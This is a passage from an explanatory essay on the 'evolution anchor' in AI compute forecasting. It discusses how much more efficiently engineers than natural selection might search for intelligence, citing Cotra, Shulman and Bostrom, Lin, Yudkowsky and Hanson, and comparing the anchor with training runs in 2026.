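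Engineers who already have a programming language and a network that learns can skip this work, though they would have to repeat all of it if they reran evolution from random chemistry. Shulman and Bostrom similarly point out that computers run on electricity, so engineers don't need to reinvent the cell's energy supply. In his slides, Shulman also treats the origin of multicellular life as irrelevant to AI design because we already have computers.

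Shulman notes that crows, dolphins and octopuses are all fairly intelligent, although the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was something like a flatworm. This may mean that intelligence evolves easily from such a beginning. But that ancestor might also have happened to have a nervous system that scales up unusually well, and the fossil record wouldn't show this. If so, later evolution started with a valuable design, and much of its apparent efficiency came from an early discovery that the anchor barely accounts for.

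Jennifer Lin raised a related objection in a 2022 review of Cotra's report. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, a rerun of evolution would need a complex environment, a set of possible brain architectures to search and something like bodies to connect those brains to the environment. Lin thinks evolution searched a much larger set of architectures than the algorithms of 2020 cover, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". For instance, brains mix signals running in both directions, and their wiring changes over a lifetime.

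A toy example shows why this could matter. Suppose a brain design involves 20 choices with ten options each, and testing one design takes 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much computation as a human brain does by age 32. Trying every combination would take 10²⁰ tests and 10⁴⁴ FLOP, a thousand times the anchor. If the choices were independent, a search could settle them one at a time with 200 tests and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The computation needed depends almost entirely on how the choices interact. If the list of choices leaves out something essential, the search won't find a working brain however much computation it uses.

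Lin did not give a figure, and Ahuja and Schmidt could not supply one. The objection would raise the anchor or make it unreliable as an upper bound, rather than shrink the discount. To use invented numbers again, if finding a suitable architecture took another 10⁴² FLOP and engineers had no shortcut for it, the forecast requirement would exceed 10⁴² FLOP however efficiently they did everything else. If they already have a suitable architecture, no extra compute is needed to find one.

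### What forecasters count as waste

Forecasters who expect to beat evolution usually point to particular kinds of waste, and evolved aids reduce some of these much more than others.

Cotra thought that animal populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would use, because ecological niches set their size and nothing adjusted it to save computation. The mathematics of recombination supports this for very large populations. In an example by Weissman and Hallatschek, making a population ten times larger raised its rate of adaptation by only about 20%. A population a tenth the size would therefore take about 1.2 times as long to adapt by the same amount, using roughly an eighth of the computation. Small populations offer no such saving, because beneficial mutations are scarce and a tenfold cut makes adaptation about ten times slower.

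Cotra also expected engineers to use tests that are less affected by luck. In nature, an animal with excellent genes can still die in a flood. In the version of MacKay's model where luck accounted for 99% of the differences that decide survival, the first generation gained only a tenth as much as it did without luck. That population already had recombination, so the benefits of sex don't reduce the efficiency engineers would gain from better tests.

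Shulman and Bostrom add reasons that have more to do with what evolution selects for. Natural selection doesn't always favour intelligence, since a bigger brain uses more energy and can take longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, using tests that gradually get harder and are shorter than a lifetime. A one-hour test would take less than 1/260,000 as long as a 30-year lifetime, but a brain that has to learn from experience would need much more than an hour.

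| Source of waste | Who points it out | Do evolution's aids reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Populations larger than necessary | Cotra | Somewhat, since recombination makes better use of large populations |
| Survival that depends on luck | Cotra | Hardly |
| Little reward for intelligence | Shulman and Bostrom | No |
| Selection for unrelated traits, such as resistance to parasites | Shulman and Bostrom | Somewhat, since recombination lets several traits improve at once |
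| Repeated lethal mutations | Shulman and Bostrom | Yes, through the genetic code and flexible development |
| No use of similarities between mutations | Shulman and Bostrom | Yes, where modular development makes useful coordinated changes likelier |

The last column is an inference from the biology. It suggests that the argument for a smaller discount is strongest against the complaints about lethal mutations and about similarities between mutations. A forecaster who based a large discount on those two complaints alone should reduce it, but one who thinks evolution was mostly selecting for traits other than intelligence has little reason to do so.

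Much of the counted computation did happen in animals nowhere near human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any time, while all humans before agriculture had fewer than 10¹⁸ between them, less than one ten-millionth of the total. A search for intelligence could abandon unpromising lines much sooner than nature did. But engineers couldn't count on saving a factor of ten million by simulating only the human line, because they wouldn't have known in advance which line that was.

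Another way to account for inefficiency is to give the evolution anchor less weight in the forecast, rather than divide its compute estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt list a criticism by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who considers evolutionary algorithms inefficient and therefore lowers the anchor's weight from Cotra's 10% to 3%. Better evidence about evolution's efficiency could raise that weight without changing any discount.

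They also distinguish between what evolution used and what people would need to simulate an evolution-like process with modern technology. Only the first is a historical quantity, and even that could be misleading if Earth was lucky, because human observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if it fails to evolve on nearly all others. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by Ege Erdil that allowing for this could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, or not at all if the abilities that matter evolved recently. Six orders of magnitude is more than the largest speed-up from sex in MacKay's model for a genome of 10⁸ bits.

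### How rarely evolution improved its own search

Yudkowsky accepts that evolution sometimes improved itself, but he takes this as evidence that it was inefficient. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* separates the process that does the searching from the things it produces. A better cat or butterfly leaves natural selection working as before, whereas sexual recombination, cells and DNA changed how the search itself works. He calls these a "tiny handful" of improvements and thinks a good programmer would come up with similar ideas in the first ten minutes. Since they still mark whole eras in the history of life, he infers that the process must have been very inefficient to begin with and that a lot of room for improvement remained.

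In a 2008 online exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, he attributed the rarity to the long-term benefit usually coming too late, which is also why second-order selection is weak.

Hanson replied that an innovation's impact "depends on a lot more than whether it is 'meta'", meaning whether it improves the search itself. He allowed that meta innovations might be larger than average, but said it also matters how much new territory an innovation opens to search. Yudkowsky did not claim otherwise. He counted animals with specialised cells as a huge advance that opened up new designs without changing the basic procedure of natural selection.

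The exchange also shows why it is hard to get the missing number from history. Hanson had tried to draw testable predictions about growth rates from Yudkowsky's account. Yudkowsky answered that he would expect sex to make new adaptations replace old ones faster, but that this need not be visible in fossils. A wolf that hunts better may displace its competitors, and the number of wolves could even fall. He wasn't sure whether sex should lead to more species or fewer, because it also keeps the members of a species mixing their genes.

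Evolution may have made few improvements to its search because selection seldom favours them or because few good ones exist, so their rarity alone is weak evidence of how much room was left. For the genetic code, Rozhoňová and colleagues found only small differences between alternatives in their simulations, which suggests that a better code would not have helped much. Other evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion is stronger. A gradient can replace an enormous number of random trials when a network has many parameters that matter, and evolution never produced a way to calculate one for a genome. Engineers can also plan a design whose half-finished versions would be useless. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is efficient but has evolved only a few times because its intermediate forms are so hard to evolve.

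Yudkowsky's list of improvements may be too short. He thought the search itself changed little between the first sexual animals and humans, while Baum and many biologists see the toolkit as a major advance. If they are right, real evolution was further ahead of mutation-only search than he assumed. The gap between real evolution and engineers would stay the same, because the toolkit helped produce the brains and bodies that engineers are trying to match.

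### Comparison with training runs in 2026

Actual AI systems offer a more direct check on the discount. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so any figure for late 2026 is approximate. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for 100 days, would do about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. So 10²⁸ FLOP is a generous round number for the largest runs of late 2026, and it is 10¹³ times less than the evolution anchor.

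In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that the best public models succeed about half the time at checkable tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This result doesn't establish whether such models are transformative in Cotra's sense.

If a system trained with 10²⁸ FLOP met that definition, the forecast requirement would be at most 10²⁸ FLOP, and the discount would have to be at least 10¹³. A discount of 10⁵ would leave a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, and even 10¹⁰ would leave 10³¹, a thousand times the largest run. The models' abilities are strong evidence that difficult software work needs far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, though they aren't yet enough to determine the exact discount.

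This comparison measures engineers against evolution as it happened, including sex, the genetic code and the toolkit, so it needs no correction for evolvability. A forecaster who took the discount from such a ratio would have no reason to reduce the discount on learning that evolution had improved its own search.

But the ratio measures much more than search efficiency. Its numerator is uncertain. The alternative estimates that Ahuja and Schmidt collect range from 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, based on the energy human bodies use, to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, for a simulation of every relevant atom. The denominator counts one training run but not the experiments that led to it. Evolution and training also selected for different things, since a language model doesn't have to grow a body, find food or fight off parasites.

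Human text may account for a large part of the gap. Language models learn from books, programs and conversations produced by brains that evolution had already built and by cultures those brains created. Baum argued that a network trained only by backpropagation has no way to discover language. Today's models use language extremely well, but this doesn't refute him, because they learned it from people who already had it.

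In 2009, Hsu guessed that the best hope for AI was to "cheat by using what nature has already given us", and suggested that if Baum was right, the future might be machine learning guided by human workers. Engineers who do this skip much of evolution's search instead of performing it more efficiently. The leading models depend on human text and demonstrations, so to separate the two kinds of saving, someone would have to train a system to match them without using either.
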